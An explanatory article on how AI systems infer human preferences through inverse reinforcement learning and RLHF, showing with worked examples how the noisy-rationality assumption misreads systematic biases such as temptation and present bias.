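# Modelling human bias when AI systems learn from people

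## How AI systems infer what people want from what they do

AI engineers often cannot write down exactly what they want a system to achieve, so they let it learn from how people carry out a task, which of two answers they prefer, or what they click on. Every method of this kind relies on an assumption about how a person's wants turn into behaviour, usually that people choose well apart from random slips. But people also procrastinate, give in to temptation, act on false beliefs and misjudge risk, all in regular patterns that psychologists and economists have described in detail. Researchers who model human bias want to know what an AI system infers wrongly when it ignores those patterns, and whether it could learn them.

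*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) distinguishes predicting a person from understanding him, using the example of a man who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes to quit. A machine that has observed the man for a year can predict almost without error whether he will smoke tomorrow. But even a perfect forecast would not determine whether a machine meant to help him should order another carton of cigarettes or a box of nicotine patches.

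### The smoker as a decision problem

Researchers usually describe such a situation as a sequential decision problem, or Markov decision process. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes its parts. The states are the situations a person can be in, and the actions are what the person can do in them. The transitions give the probability that an action in one state leads to another. The reward function represents what the person wants by giving a numerical value to each outcome or action. The discount factor, written γ and usually between 0 and 1, is the number by which a value is multiplied for each further step of delay. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

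A simple model of the smoker, with invented numbers, has two states, addicted and free, and each step is one day. While he is addicted, smoking gives him a reward of 1 and keeps him addicted. Abstaining gives him a reward of −2 and a probability of one half of being free the next day; otherwise he stays addicted. Each free day gives him a reward of 4, and once he is free, he stays free. The discount factor γ is 0.8.

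What should he do? That depends on the value of each state, meaning the total discounted reward he can expect from there if he acts as well as possible. The Bellman equation ties these values together. In words, a state is worth the reward of the best action available in it plus the discounted value of wherever that action is likely to lead. In symbols:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

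Here s is the current state, a is an action, R is the reward function, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The expression in square brackets is the value of taking action a in state s, usually written Q(s, a).

For the smoker, freedom is worth 4 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.64 × 4 and so on, which adds up to 20. The addicted state is worth 10. Abstaining gives −2 + 0.8 × (½ × 20 + ½ × 10) = 10, whereas smoking today and abstaining from tomorrow gives 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9. So if he had these wants and chose perfectly, he would abstain every day until he was free. If a free day were worth 1 instead of 4, the best policy would be to smoke daily, and the addicted state would be worth 5.

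Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs this calculation backwards to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. Suppose an observer assumes that the man chooses perfectly and knows every number except the value of a free day. From his daily smoking, the observer can calculate that a free day is worth at most 2.5 to him, since a perfect chooser would abstain if it were worth more. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion is false because the man does not choose perfectly.

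Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem, partly with models of human and animal behaviour in mind. Economists had already been doing something similar, which they called structural estimation. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, then stated the problem formally. They characterised the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms, one of which needs only a finite set of observed action sequences. They also found that a great many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a difficulty they called degeneracy and one the field still faces. Arora and Doshi give the extreme case of a reward of zero for everything, which makes every action equally good and so fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell's heuristic remedy was to prefer the reward function that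 most clearly distinguishes the observed policy from other policies.

### Bayes' rule and the human model

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. A more forgiving approach, which *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) credits to Ramachandran and Amir in 2007, treats the reward function as something to be uncertain about and applies Bayes' rule:

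P(reward function | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward function) × P(reward function)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The left side is the probability of a reward function after the observer sees the behaviour. The first term on the right is the likelihood, the probability that a person with that reward function would behave in this way. The last term is the prior, the probability the observer gave that reward function before seeing the behaviour.

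To compute the likelihood from a record of the man's smoking, someone has to assume a rule that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. This rule is the human model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it a behavioural model; other authors call it a planner. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which model to use, but as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, each model of the demonstrator yields a different likelihood function. Without a human model, the likelihood is undefined, so nothing follows about what the man wants.

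An example with two candidate reward functions shows how much the choice of human model matters. One describes a man who wants to quit, for whom a free day is worth 4, and the other a contented smoker, for whom it is worth 1. Suppose the observer starts by thinking them equally likely, then sees the man smoke ten cigarettes in ten days. In one possible human model, people have a 90% chance of taking the better action each day and a 10% chance of taking the worse one. Each cigarette is then nine times as probable if the man is a contented smoker, so ten cigarettes bring the odds that he is contented to about 3.5 billion to one.

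Now suppose the human model allows for temptation, so that a man who wants to quit still smokes on eight days in ten. Each day of smoking then favours contentment by only nine to eight. After ten such days the odds are a little over three to one, a probability of about 76%. If temptation were strong enough for both men to smoke equally often, the observer would learn nothing from the ten days about whether the man wants to quit.

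The nine-in-ten rule is a crude version of noisy rationality, the field's default assumption that people are more likely to choose better options and err only at random. Evans and colleagues showed that a program can reach a different conclusion without that assumption. They gave it three episodes in which a simulated diner ate twice at a donut shop and once at a vegetarian café. When its model of the diner allowed for giving in to nearby temptations, the program put a probability of 0.59 on the diner preferring the café. Without that allowance, it inferred that the diner preferred the donut shop and treated the café visit as a random error. A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even, but three meals may not justify more confidence.

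People seem to reason about one another in much this way. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 volunteers a dot, described as an alien, moving through a maze with three marked goals, and asked which goal it was heading for. They then compared the volunteers' ratings with the answers Bayes' rule gives if the dot plans its route sensibly but with some noise. The correlation was 0.82 when the model gave the dot a single fixed goal, and 0.97 when the goal could change on the way. Much of the difference came from detours, which a single-goal model can only explain as noise.

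A simple rule of thumb (the dot wants whatever it last moved towards) reached 0.96, so the 0.97 is weak evidence on its own. Better evidence comes from trials in which the dot went around a wall even though a gap in the wall offered a short cut to goal B. At one point in these trials, the dot's latest moves fitted goals A and B equally well, and the rule of thumb gave the two nearly equal ratings. The volunteers rated A almost twice as likely as B, evidently because something heading for B would have used the gap. These results measure agreement with human observers. A dot has no real goal, so the experiment does not show how often such inferences are right about people.

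### Slips, biases and missing information

People's behaviour can depart from what they want for different reasons, and a model of human behaviour that treats them all as noise will wrongly represent some of them. A woman choosing a film might make a random error by tapping the title next to the one she meant. On another evening she may miss in the other direction, and over a hundred evenings the errors largely cancel out.

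The smoker's bias is systematic. It pushes him the same way every evening, so his errors don't cancel out. If an observer has the wrong human model, watching him for longer only makes it more certain of the wrong answer, which is why the odds reached the billions after ten cigarettes.

Lack of information is a separate problem. In a 2017 essay on the pitfalls of IRL, Steinhardt and Evans imagined someone who travels to a café that has already closed. He may have planned well given what he believed, but an observer who assumes he knew the opening hours has to find another motive, and might conclude that he wanted a walk. To infer his wants correctly, the human model has to represent his beliefs too.

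### Demonstrations, comparisons and clicks

AI developers observe behaviour in three main forms. One is a demonstration, in which a person performs the task. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) had in mind tasks like driving, in which people trade off many aims at once and would struggle to put numbers on them. In a well-known application described by Arora and Doshi, researchers used recorded data to infer an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight, then used the resulting reward function to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

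Pairwise comparisons are easier for people to give, because they only have to say which of two things they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers use many of these judgements to train a reward model, which learns to give preferred answers higher scores. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Training the reward model requires a model of the human, in the form of an assumption about how reliably raters pick the answer that is better by their own standards. The review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) accordingly treats the alignment of language models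 as a branch of IRL.

Everyday choices are by far the most plentiful source of data on what people want. Steinhardt and Evans pointed to Facebook's logs, which contain trillions of data points and record both the state (what the screen showed) and the action (a click or a scroll). Such logs miss people who seldom use a computer, and they are a poor guide to wants that have little to do with screens, such as a taste for physical activity. Unlike demonstrations and ratings, everyday choices aren't meant to show anything or answer a question, and people may well regret some of them, such as scrolling at midnight.

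### Why infer a reward function at all

A developer could skip the inference and train a system to copy what people do, but a system that copied the smoker perfectly would reproduce his mistake and smoke every day. Arora and Doshi also repeat an argument of Russell's that even slight changes in the environment can make a learned policy useless, whereas a reward function still applies and at most needs extending to the new situations. If the smoker is offered a nicotine patch, an option he never had during the observations, a copied policy doesn't specify what to do with it. A system with his reward function can calculate the patch's value by entering its effects into the Bellman equation. In slides for a talk on their restaurant work, Evans and colleagues described the reward function as the "enduring cause" of behaviour and the policy as its "contingent effects".

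*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) compared training a small language model to copy example answers with training it on a reward inferred from them. The model had three billion parameters, and another model judged its answers against those of the untrained original. With 4,000 examples and ties excluded, copying won 79.0% of comparisons, the inferred reward won 72.1%, and copying followed by the inferred reward won 85.8%. With only 500 examples, the inferred reward did better than copying, 64.6% to 57.9%, although the margins of error overlap.

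The two methods seem to work best together, at least at this scale. The inferred reward drew on another model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, but those ratings alone cannot explain the gain. When Wiliński and colleagues trained the copying model directly on them, its win rate was only 73.8%. The experiment does not show how the methods handle human bias, because GPT-5.1 wrote the example answers, so they did not reflect any person's temptations.

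How closely the inferred reward must match what a person wants also depends on what it is for. Skalse and Abate note that when the aim is to imitate someone, the reward function need not match his real intentions as long as it helps the imitation. Abbeel and Ng accepted that their own algorithm might never recover the expert's true reward function. A system that is supposed to serve the smoker, however, needs to infer what he really wants. If its model of him leaves out temptation, it will infer that he loves cigarettes, and it may then supply them more efficiently than he did, making sure that he never runs out.

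## The standard assumption of rational choice with random error

A rule that people take the better action nine times in ten, whatever the actions are, is a poor description of how people err. Hardly anyone would choose a broken leg over a bruise, but many people will pick the slightly worse of two sandwiches. Noisy rationality allows for this by making errors rarer as they become more costly. It gives the probability that a person in state s takes action a as

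P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b))

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, Q(s, a) is the value of the action from the Bellman equation, and the sum runs over every action b the person could take. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β times its value), and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the probability of taking the best action approaches 1. Many researchers call this model Boltzmann rationality, because physicists use the same formula for how particles spread over energy levels.

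For the smoker who wants to quit, abstaining was worth 10 and smoking 9, so the formula predicts that he abstains on 73% of days if β = 1 and on 99.3% if β = 5. At β = 1, the probability that he smokes ten cigarettes in ten days is about two in a million. For the contented smoker, smoking is worth 5 and abstaining 2, and the same ten days have a probability of 62%, also at β = 1. An observer who began with even odds would now think contentment about 310,000 times as likely as wanting to quit. The nine-in-ten rule gave a more extreme ratio, in the billions, but if the man does want to quit, both rules favour the wrong conclusion.

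### The two-option form used in RLHF

If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers that a rater compares, the general formula becomes

P(A over B) = exp(β · r(A)) / [exp(β · r(A)) + exp(β · r(B))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β · r(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [r(A) − r(B)]))

The function 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, often written σ(x). Statisticians know this two-option rule as the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking things from paired comparisons. It is easiest to read in terms of odds:

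ln [P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = β · [r(A) − r(B)]

The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. Doubling every reward and halving β doesn't change it either, so many developers leave β out, which is the same as setting it to 1. They then train the reward model by adjusting its scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

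### From choice theory to robots with off switches

The formula is much older than reward learning. The psychologist Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from the assumption that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on which other options are available. This assumption can give odd results. If the smoker's shop starts to stock a second, identical brand of cigarettes, he can abstain, which is worth 10, or buy either brand, which is worth 9. At β = 1, his chance of abstaining falls from 73% to 58%, although nothing he cares about has changed.

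Economists, following Daniel McFadden's work of 1973, usually derive the formula by adding a random amount to the value of each option. This amount stands for influences on the choice that the analyst can't see, such as individual tastes. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, apply the derivation to RLHF. The model adds a random amount to each answer's value to the rater, who picks the answer with the higher total. If the random amounts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula. The coefficient β is 1 divided by the spread of the random amounts. The derivation needs them to have the same distribution for every answer, but a bias favours one kind of answer over another.

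Around 2007 and 2008, several groups of IRL researchers with different motives replaced the assumption of perfect choice with the exponential form. Brian Ziebart and colleagues did so in 2008 with maximum-entropy IRL, which assigns probabilities to whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Many probability distributions can match a demonstrator's average behaviour, and they choose the most random one to avoid assuming anything more about the person. This choice is a sensible way to handle ignorance, but it isn't evidence that people err in this way.

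Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) gave a related justification in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They showed that if a person settles for options that fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average, the formula describes the most random way that person could choose. β is smaller when the shortfall is larger.

Their main contribution was to treat many other kinds of human behaviour as noisy choices too. To interpret a behaviour, a designer has to specify the options the person had and what each would have meant for the robot. Someone who switches a robot off, for instance, could have done nothing. If they press the switch, the robot's trajectory is to stop where it is, and if they do nothing, it follows the trajectory it had planned. The usual formula can therefore treat the press as a choice between two trajectories. The same reasoning works for spoken instructions, for physically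 pushing a robot arm, and for a pristine carpet beside a paved path, which suggests that people have chosen not to walk on it.

The weak point is that the observer cannot see which options a person was choosing from and has to guess. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse. For example, if the observer assumes that a man who has never heard of nicotine patches could have chosen them, it will conclude that he dislikes them.

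### Why the assumption has lasted

The best argument for noisy rationality is that an observer who assumes perfect choice can't accommodate mistakes. A person with β = 5 who chooses between two options whose values differ by 1 will pick the worse one about once in 150 choices. The first time this happens, an observer who assumes perfect choice must rule out her true reward function, and no later evidence can restore it. Under noisy rationality, if the only rival hypothesis is that she has the opposite preference with equal strength, one mistake only cancels the evidence from one correct choice.

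Under noisy rationality, how often raters choose one option over another also shows how strongly they prefer it. If they always chose the better option, their choices would reveal only the order. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and A to C 95% of the time, A's value exceeds B's by about 1/β and C's by about 3/β. B's value must then exceed C's by about 2/β, so raters should choose B over C about 88% of the time, which developers can check. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a proposal for training AI on the preferences of a varied population, says the noisy-rationality model misses nuances of human decision-making but captures that mistakes are more likely when two options are close in value.

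However, this measure of strength can mislead. Raters may spot a spelling mistake 99% of the time but a dangerous error in a drug dose only 60% of the time, because the dose is hard to check. Applying the formula to those figures gives good spelling more than ten times the value of a safe dose.

The assumption also makes models easy to fit and requires little data. With one value per option and a single β, any local optimum is also a global one, so standard methods find the best-fitting values quickly. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) contrasts the assumption with training a model to imitate people, which needs a lot of data from the setting in question and may not carry over to another. When people are close to optimal, noisy rationality can predict their behaviour in settings where nobody has observed them.

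Rational choice with random error remains the default assumption in 2026. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses it for demonstrations and comparisons but has separate formulas for ratings and stops. The usual version in language-model training is simpler. According to *PEBS* (2026), a proposal for correcting differences between raters, the standard method pools everyone's judgements and discards the record of who made them. The resulting reward model fits an average rater who may not correspond to any actual person.

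### What no fixed β can represent

For any β above zero, the formula gives the better of two options a probability of more than one half, so it cannot describe a person who usually picks the worse one. When people do this, fitting the formula to their choices gives the worse option the higher estimated value.

Suppose that two answers to a medical question differ in tone. Answer A is correct but cautious, and answer B is wrong but confident. By the raters' own standards A is better, yet the confident tone sways them and they pick B 75% of the time. Let d be the lead in reward that the fitted model gives to B, so d = r(B) − r(A). The average log-likelihood of a comparison is

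L(d) = 0.75 · ln σ(βd) + 0.25 · ln σ(−βd)

The best-fitting d is where the slope of L is zero. The slope is β · [0.75 − σ(βd)], so σ(βd) must equal 0.75. That means odds of three to one, or exp(βd) = 3, and therefore

d = ln 3 / β ≈ 1.10 / β

The result is positive for every positive β, so the worse answer always gets the higher reward.

| Assumed β | Fitted lead of the worse answer | Predicted share of raters choosing it |
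|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.99 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.20 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 75% |

Changing β rescales the rewards but doesn't change their order. The scale still matters in RLHF, where the language model is penalised for moving away from its starting point. A larger gap in reward pushes harder against that penalty, so a low β, which widens the gap, could even strengthen the push towards the wrong answer.

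The last column of the table is perhaps more worrying, because the model reproduces the raters' behaviour exactly. A developer who checks how well it predicts their choices will find nothing wrong. The same check does reveal some other failures. In an example from Dong and colleagues, raters as a group prefer the first of three answers to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each time by two to one. The three log-odds add up to 3 · ln 2, but differences in reward around a loop must add up to zero, so no set of rewards can fit those choices, whatever β is.

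More data does not help either. With β = 1 and 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for B's lead runs from about 0.65 to 1.55, and with 10,000 it runs from 1.05 to 1.14. The extra comparisons make the estimate of the bias's effect more precise, but the model still treats that effect as value.

A real reward model scores many answers using shared features, so comparisons unaffected by the bias could raise the correct answer's score. Still, in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) found much what the derivation predicts. They took questions designed to trigger cognitive biases and built training labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. They then trained language models on the resulting rewards, with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.0. On the larger set of questions, each model was right only about 1.7%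 of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training. On a much smaller set, with 21 test questions, they were right 9–10% of the time.

The labels were right 25% of the time, so the trained models did far worse than their labels. This is probably because reinforcement learning favours whichever answer scores higher, so a three-to-one preference in the labels becomes a nearly certain one in the model. The bias in this experiment was simulated, so the figures don't show how often real raters have it. Horter and colleagues prevented the drop in accuracy by using a bias detector to vary β from one comparison to the next.

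The same weakness appears when behaviour is repeated. Laidlaw and Dragan describe a person who can walk to work by three routes and, four days running, takes one that is not the best. If the observer already knows the person's reward function, noisy rationality still predicts the best route on the fifth day, because it treats each day's error as independent. If the observer is trying to infer the reward function, it will conclude that the person likes something about the longer walk.

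One alternative, tested in 2022, assumes that people make a noisy choice of policy and then stick to it, so their past habits are evidence of how they will act later. In a cooperative cooking game, this predicted people's moves far better than noisy rationality did. But the players' goal was known in advance, so the experiments tested only prediction and left inferring what people want to later work.

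### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

A single β may be too crude, and an obvious improvement is to measure it for each type of feedback. Steering a robot with an awkward joystick is harder than saying which of two paths looks better, so demonstrations should probably have a lower β than comparisons. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested this in simulated grid worlds. They gave each simulated person known goals, calculated the β that best explained the resulting feedback, and used it to infer an unknown reward function. When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted β did much better than the default of 1, and about as well as the true value.

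They also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If a person never errs, her true reward function is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the observer assumes. If she makes a mistake, its probability under her true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. An observer unsure of β should therefore assume a low value, which keeps it less certain of its conclusions.

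Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β helped with people who undervalued the future and with those who attended only to the most intense moments of an experience, but not with those who overestimated their chances of a good outcome. Even where it helped, an observer who fitted β often did much worse than one who knew the true bias. Fitting β seems to help mainly because a low β makes the observer draw weaker conclusions from behaviour it cannot explain. In the most short-sighted cases, the noisy-rational model could match the behaviour closely, but almost every candidate reward function matched it equally well.

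A study with seven volunteers, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls, had similar results. Fitting β improved what the system learned from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which the volunteers answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request.

That choice depends on β too. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were reliable, and less informative when they were not. Larian and colleagues, analysing very reliable teachers in 2026, found that demonstrations narrow down the reward function fastest when there are only a few, but unlimited comparisons narrow it down furthest.

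### Fitting β to each person

Raters also differ, and some click at random to get paid sooner. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give each rater a separate β between −1 and 1 and learn these values together with the rewards. A rater with a β of 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model, one with 0 picks at random, and one with −1 tends to choose the worse option, as a saboteur would.

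Unlike a positive β, a negative β can represent a worker who tends to prefer the worse answer. But the choice probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the difference in reward, so flipping the sign of every reward and every worker's β leaves them unchanged. The data therefore fit equally well whether the workers are honest and prefer the better answer or are saboteurs who prefer the worse one, and the modeller has to assume one or the other. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand emotion, makes such an assumption explicit through a prior that puts annotators' average reliability at about 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1.

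With that settled, the method deals well with careless and hostile workers. Shejole and colleagues used about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces was older and added simulated spammers until they made up 44% of the workforce. Methods that estimated each worker's reliability held up, while plain Bradley-Terry got much worse. Without the added spammers, the gain over plain Bradley-Terry was tiny (79.2% of pairs in the right order, compared with 79.0%), although the dataset's creators had already removed some unreliable workers.

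A method that estimates β for each rater and assumes most raters are reliable can fail when most of them share a bias. Suppose that three raters in four always choose a confident but wrong medical answer, and the fourth always chooses the correct one. If all the comparisons are of this kind, the method will give the three a positive β and the fourth a negative one. It will then count her correct choices as further evidence for the wrong answer.

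*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes letting β depend on the situation, so that the model can represent people who are careful at some moments and careless at others. But as long as β stays positive, the better option is still the more likely choice in every situation.

To get the sign right without treating people as saboteurs, the formula needs a term for the bias itself. Shejole and colleagues describe two earlier models with such terms, one from 2019 for irrelevant features such as an item's position on the screen, and one from 2024 for favouring items from a particular group. In the medical example, let c be the push that a confident tone gives to the log-odds. The fitted lead of the wrong answer is then

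d = (ln 3 − c) / β

If c is greater than about 1.10, d is negative and the correct answer scores higher. But the raters' 75% fits c = 0 and c = 2 equally well, so c has to be estimated from other comparisons or from what psychologists already know about the bias.

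## Present bias and procrastination in formal models

To represent procrastination or temptation, a human model needs what economists call a discount function, a rule for how much weight a person gives to rewards and costs at different delays. The weight is 1 for whatever happens now and usually falls as the delay grows. Exponential discounting, the form in the Bellman equation, multiplies a value by the discount factor γ for each step of delay. Hyperbolic discounting divides a value by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how steeply the weight falls. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting adds one step to exponential discounting by also multiplying every future value by the present-bias factor b, which is below 1.

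| Discount function | Today | Tomorrow | In 30 days | In 31 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (γ = 0.99) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.740 | 0.732 |
| Hyperbolic (k = 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0323 | 0.0313 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic (b = 0.5, γ = 0.99) | 1 | 0.495 | 0.370 | 0.366 |

In the exponential row, each day of delay reduces the reward's remaining value by 1%. In the hyperbolic row, the first day reduces it by half and the thirty-first by only about 3%. In the quasi-hyperbolic row, the first day's drop is similarly steep, and each later day reduces the value by 1%.

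Psychologists such as George Ainslie used hyperbolic discounting to explain why people choose immediate rewards. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) recounts that Phelps and Pollak devised the quasi-hyperbolic form in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about later ones, and that David Laibson applied it to individual self-control in 1994. Economists now use it more than any other model of present bias, partly because it adds only one parameter to the standard model.

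### Why some plans reverse

Suppose someone with k = 1 can have 100 dollars now or 110 tomorrow. She gives tomorrow's money a weight of one half, so the 110 is worth 55 to her and she takes the 100. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, the 100 is worth 100/31 = 3.23 and the 110 is worth 110/32 = 3.44, so she would rather wait the extra day for the 110.

Evans and colleagues use this example to show that she will not follow her plan. On the 30th day she takes the 100, but her preference changes before then. When the 100 is nine days away, both payments are worth exactly 10 to her, and after that she prefers the smaller one. A k of 1 means very steep discounting, but with these amounts any k above 0.1 leads to a reversal.

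With quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the preference reverses all at once. If b = 0.5 and γ = 1, she values the 110 at 55 and the 100 at 50, so she prefers the 110 until the day the 100 falls due. On that day she values the 100 in full and prefers it to the 110, which she still values at 55.

Exponential discounting never reverses a preference in this way. Suppose a person compares x dollars after d days with y dollars m days later. She prefers the earlier payment if

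γ^d · x > γ^(d+m) · y

Dividing both sides by γ^d, which is positive, gives

x > γ^m · y

The delay d has dropped out, so she gives the same answer on every day until the earlier payment arrives. The same holds for plans with many rewards and costs, because moving two such plans n days further away multiplies both totals by γ^n without changing which is larger.

Skalse and Abate (2025) point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that no other discount function has this property. They credit the proof to a 1955 paper by the economist Robert Strotz and to later work by Lattimore and Hutter. Suppose a person chooses between two payments one day apart. If the extra day takes off a larger proportion of the value at one delay than at another, then for some pair of amounts the person will take the earlier payment at the first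 delay and wait at the second. Ruling this out requires every extra day to take off the same proportion, which is exponential discounting.

In their own example, buying a gym membership has utility −1, exercising at the next step has utility −16, and the benefits one step later have utility 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so the person buys the membership. When it is time to exercise, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. She has paid for a membership she doesn't use, although her circumstances are just as she expected. The best policy is no longer obvious, because her preferences when she bought the membership conflict with her preferences at the gym, and which should count is partly an ethical question.

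### Impatience without broken plans

A person with a low γ cares little about the future, but she doesn't change her mind as time passes. Cheung (2024), in an encyclopedia entry, compares two people who both discount exponentially. At every date, the more impatient one prefers the smaller, sooner reward, and the more patient one prefers the larger, later reward.

If the smoker's rewards are the same as before (1 for smoking, −2 for abstaining, 4 for each free day) but his γ is 0.5 instead of 0.8, smoking every day is worth 2 to him, and one attempt at quitting today is worth only 0.5. So he smokes today and is happy to expect that he will smoke tomorrow.

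Now suppose γ is 0.8 again, but he also has a present-bias factor of 0.7. He believes that if he smokes today, he will start trying to quit tomorrow, which makes tomorrow's addicted state worth 10. His two options today are

smoke: 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.6

abstain: −2 + 0.7 × 0.8 × (½ × 20 + ½ × 10) = 6.4

So he smokes today. When he plans for tomorrow, b has no effect on the comparison, because it shrinks everything that happens tomorrow or later by the same factor. He therefore plans to abstain, as an unbiased man would. But when tomorrow arrives, the figures are 6.6 and 6.4 again, so he smokes again.

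Both men smoke every day, but only the present-biased one keeps resolving to stop. A low constant discount factor γ can explain why someone never starts a diet or a savings plan, but not why he plans to start one and then drops the plan for no new reason.

### Naive, sophisticated and partly naive people

Economists call a present-biased smoker naive if he smokes today because he wrongly believes he will quit tomorrow. A sophisticated person has the same bias but correctly predicts what she will do later. Strotz and Pollak described both types decades ago.

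A sophisticated man with the smoker's wants and bias would not smoke every day. If he expected to smoke forever, he would value today's cigarette at 3.8 and an attempt to quit at 5, so he would try to quit.

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives an example with a deadline. Someone has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so the cost of writing is 3 on the first Saturday, then 5, 8 and 13. The reward comes later and is the same whichever Saturday she chooses, so only the costs matter. Her b is 1/2 and her γ is 1.

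A person without present bias writes the report on the first Saturday, when it costs 3. For people with present bias, the choice depends on when they expect to write it if they wait.

| Saturday | Cost today | Naive person compares | Sophisticated person compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 with ½ × 5 = 2.5: waits | 3 with ½ × 5 = 2.5: waits |
| 2 | 5 | 5 with ½ × 8 = 4: waits | 5 with ½ × 13 = 6.5: writes |
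| 3 | 8 | 8 with ½ × 13 = 6.5: waits | 8 with ½ × 13 = 6.5: would wait |
| 4 | 13 | has to write | would have to write |

On the first Saturday, the naive person plans to write her report the following week and miss the second film. A week later, she plans to miss the third instead. She keeps putting the report off until she has to miss the best film, which is worth 13 to her.

The sophisticated person works backwards from the deadline. She knows that on the third Saturday she would rather see the film than write, which would leave the report for the fourth. So on the second Saturday she is choosing between giving up 5 now and giving up 13 in two weeks, and she writes. She knows this on the first Saturday, so she can safely wait one week, and she ends up giving up 5. On the second Saturday, the two people have the same preferences and differ only in what they expect to do on the third.

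Sophistication isn't always an advantage. O'Donoghue and Rabin change the story to give the person a coupon for one of the same four films. The films are now immediate rewards of 3, 5, 8 and 13, and an unbiased person waits for the last one. The naive person also plans to wait, but on the third Saturday she gives in, because an immediate 8 is worth more to her than half of 13. The sophisticated person foresees that she would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second she would go at once, because 5 is more than half of 8. On the first Saturday she therefore expects that waiting would only get her the second film, and because 3 is more than half of 5, she uses her coupon on the worst of the four films.

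A sophisticated person can even act too early on an unpleasant task. In another of their examples, a student must write a paper on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday, and the match on television gets better each day. An unbiased student would write it on Saturday. The sophisticated student knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday, so she writes it on Friday. Someone watching her might think she had the opposite of a present bias.

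For unpleasant tasks, O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that a naive person can lose a great deal even if b is very close to 1, because many small delays can add up. A sophisticated person with the same slight bias can lose only a little. For immediate pleasures, the sophisticated person is the one who can lose a great deal, because she may give in one step earlier, and then one step earlier again.

O'Donoghue and Rabin think that most people are partly sophisticated and partly naive about their future self-control. Some people check into clinics or join savings clubs that limit what they can do later, which a naive person would see no reason to do. But many of the same people predict that they will resist tempting food tomorrow and then fail to.

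Their 2000 paper formally defines the mixture. A partly naive person has a true factor b but believes that her future factor will be higher, though still below 1. In the report example, suppose her true b is 1/2. If she believes it will be 0.6, she writes on the second Saturday, like the sophisticated person. If she believes it will be 0.7, she expects to write on the third Saturday if she waits, so she keeps waiting and ends up losing 13, like the naive person. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that in any given situation a person must have some minimum amount of naivety to procrastinate badly, but also that any amount, however small, is enough in some situation.

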